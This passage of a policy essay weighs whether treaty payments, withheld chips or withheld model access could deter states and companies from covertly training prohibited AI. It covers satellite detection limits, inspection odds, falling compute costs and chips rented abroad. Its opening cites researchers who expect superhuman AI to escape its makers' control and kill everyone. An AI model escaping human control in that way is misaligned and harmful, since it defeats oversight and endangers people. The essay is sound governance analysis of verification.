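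Leaders may disagree about whether secretly training advanced AI would benefit them at all. Scher and colleagues expect AI far beyond human ability to escape its makers' control and kill everyone. A government that shared this view would see success as harmful and would not need to be paid to refrain. A government that feared a rival was already cheating might race to avoid defeat, and no plausible payment would reassure it. Payments matter most for governments that see some advantage in secret training but do not think their survival depends on it.

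### Smaller clusters and faster projects

Discovery can stop a covert project only if it comes before the project succeeds. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) counts a warning as early if it comes before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. The CFC-11 producers in China operated for about five years before scientists reported the emissions. If covert AI training went undetected for a similar time, it could succeed before the fund had grounds to withhold payments.

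Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. This estimate comes from a single study, in which a classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But a state that tried to hide its data centres might conceal 10,000 chips or more, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not entirely rule out a hidden site with 100,000.

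Inspectors can combine images with other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records and checking buildings against their designs for hidden rooms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on research, some of them aimed at covert projects. Checking known data centres seems easier than finding covert projects, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that this could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

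Smaller sites are also far more common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that could each power at least 100 H100s. The MIRI draft allows no more than 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country. If a country had 1,000 such sites and inspectors chose among them at random, they would have a 2 per cent chance of visiting the right one in a given year. They would need good intelligence to raise the odds.

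A dangerous project needs fewer chips each year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today, and therefore a site that is hard to hide, would need 10,000 in about two years, which is near the limit of satellite detection. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) later estimated that the computing needed falls to about a sixth each year, which would shorten the two years to about 15 months.

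Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Suppose a dangerous model took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could train it in about four months.

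To catch up with the leading AI companies in four months, a hidden site of that size would also need the algorithms, the data and the results of many earlier experiments. But a state that had already learned how to train such a model could do so between two annual payments. In the one-time-prize model, the limit for a four-month project is about 10 payments with a 20 per cent annual chance of discovery, and 9.3 with no inspectors at all. Inspectors raise the limit very little because they have only four months to find the project.

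Monthly payments would let the fund cut off money sooner, but they would not help inspectors find a covert project sooner. The fund could also hold back several years of payments as a deposit, so a state would have more to lose from the start. Neither change would deter violations for long if the amount of computing needed for AI training kept shrinking. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research into more efficient algorithms as well as the use of chips. The research restrictions are harder to verify, since a few researchers with ordinary computers might make an important discovery.

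### When a company acts without its government

An AI company may train a prohibited model without telling its government, much as foam makers in China secretly used CFC-11. Withholding money would then work only if officials could find and punish the company.

AI companies can also train models in countries where they have few offices or staff. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. Tencent, another Chinese company, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are much faster than H100s. American export controls restrict the sale of these chips to China, but renting them abroad was legal.

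If a rental like this broke a future treaty, the developer, the chips' owner and the data center could be in three different countries. The MIRI draft would make each government responsible for what happened in its territory. A fund could follow the same rule and withhold part of each country's payment. But the host may know only that its customer is using a lot of computing power, and the customer's government may not know which model the company is training. Withholding money from both would punish at least one government that had no practical way to prevent the breach.

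A fund could set duties that host governments are able to meet, such as identifying large customers, letting inspectors check how those customers use the chips, and reporting any that refuse. A host that did all this would keep its payment even if a customer deceived it.

### Which states would care about the money?

If the fund were divided equally among the world's people, the countries most able to train advanced AI in secret would care least about losing the money. A pool of $100 billion would pay each country about $12 per inhabitant. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, that would equal 1.2 per cent of national output, nearly as much as Pakistan lost when American aid stopped. In the United States, it would be about a hundredth of 1 per cent.

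| Recipient | Possible gain from cheating | Value of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rich AI power | A strategic advantage, perhaps a lasting one | Very small beside its economy |
| Chip-producing state | Profit, or chips for its own use | Significant only if its share is large |
| State that hosts data centres | Taxes and fees from an illegal customer | Potentially much larger than the gain |

The rich power may also control the decision to withhold its payments. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition can't find a violation or order a surprise inspection unless its leaders, initially the United States and China, agree. If a fund adopted the same rule, neither government could lose its payments without its own consent. In 1995 the ozone treaty's members overrode Russia's lone objection, but they did not depend on Russia to run the treaty. A rich power whose companies design most of the chips might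 pay more into the fund than it received, and could retaliate by keeping the permit revenue.

The chip-producing state has a similar advantage if it collects the rent before passing it on. An international auction of chip permits would prevent this if manufacturers could not ship chips without a permit. The state would then depend on the fund for its share of the rent, though its leaders would probably still care much more about their own chip industry than about that share.

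Host states are the best candidates for payments. Suppose a company wants to train a prohibited model in a small country under a five-year contract worth $1.2 billion. If the government collects a tenth of that in taxes and fees, it gains $24 million a year. Even if the annual chance of discovery is only 5 per cent, under the basic model a payment of $53 million a year, about 0.05 per cent of the $100 billion fund, is enough to make refusal worthwhile.

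This calculation leaves out other business that the host could lose. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and much of the region's capacity will serve Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years. If strict inspections drove those customers to a country outside the treaty, the host could lose far more than $24 million a year. To prevent this, the fund would have to bring most potential hosts into the treaty at about the same time, or persuade chip suppliers not to sell to the others.

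### The case for paying states

Payments could be useful even if they cannot stop a determined government by themselves. They could persuade states with no AI industry to join the treaty, which might otherwise see little reason to accept its burdens. They could also secure cooperation that is easy to provide and verify, such as registering data centres, reporting chip imports and admitting inspectors. Members of the Kyoto Protocol corrected their emissions accounts when they lost the right to sell allowances, and a register of chips should be no harder to produce.

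Better cooperation would then make cheating riskier for everyone. If information from host states raised the chance of discovery from 5 to 20 per cent a year, a given payment could deter four times as many covert chips. For a three-year project, the largest one-time prize it could deter a state from pursuing would rise by less, from about 12 times the payment to 21 times. Paying $50 million to a host that opens its data centres might do more to deter cheating than adding the same amount to a rich power's share.

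Money could also encourage people to report violations. The MIRI draft would give whistleblowers legal protection and asylum but would not pay them. Scher and colleagues consider rewards but warn that governments may see them as payments to citizens for betraying their country. Rewarding states that report suspicious foreign customers might cause less offence. The fund would have to pay only after inspectors had confirmed a report, because paying for unconfirmed reports would give governments a reason to accuse their competitors.

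### The case against relying on them

The strongest objection is that most of the fund's money would go to countries that could not cheat, while the few that could would hardly miss their payments. Giving the major powers a larger share would help only if they thought they had fairly little to gain from cheating. It would also leave less for the hosts and poorer members whose cooperation is easier to buy.

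The payments could help a state cheat. At the capped price of about $51,000 a chip, $1 billion would buy nearly 20,000 H100s. If the treaty tracks new chips well, the state could not legally take them to a hidden site, but the money could also pay for engineers, electricity and older, unregistered chips. Requiring recipients to spend the money on schools or hospitals might not prevent this, because the government could move its own money from those budgets to the secret project.

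Withholding money also would not stop a covert project already under way, such as a hidden data centre, and the state might respond by expelling inspectors, as North Korea did after it lost its fuel oil shipments. For this reason, the MIRI draft relies on sanctions and force, which can damage the project but carry much greater risks, including war.

### Withholding chips or model access instead

Withholding chips both penalises a state and limits its ability to train AI. Losing chips also matters to rich countries that would not miss the cash. The United States already uses chips as a bargaining tool. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using them to reach deals with countries courted by both the United States and China, and CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, recommended building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia if those countries accept security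 safeguards. Because one government sets the terms in these cases, a recipient may worry that it will lose its chips over an unrelated dispute.

Unlike cash, chips that a state has already received can themselves be used to break the treaty. O'Keefe warns that a state might leave with shared computing equipment or a copy of an AI model. Withholding the next delivery would then have little effect until the old chips became outdated.

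New chips could be designed to prevent this. Scher and colleagues suggest a system in which a chip keeps working only if several members regularly renew its licence. Each renewal would act like another tranche, which the coalition could withhold long after delivering the chip. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could resist a capable government. Millions of existing chips would lack these controls.

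Access to a model over the internet is easier to withdraw, since the provider can stop it within minutes and the customer never has a copy. It could be valuable to a country with few chips of its own. But a rich AI power would have its own models, and other states could fall back on models that anyone can download, though these might be less capable. Cutting off access could also disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on it, and the providers would lose a paying customer. A fund that stops a cash payment, by contrast, keeps the money and can pay it later if the accusation turns out to be wrong.
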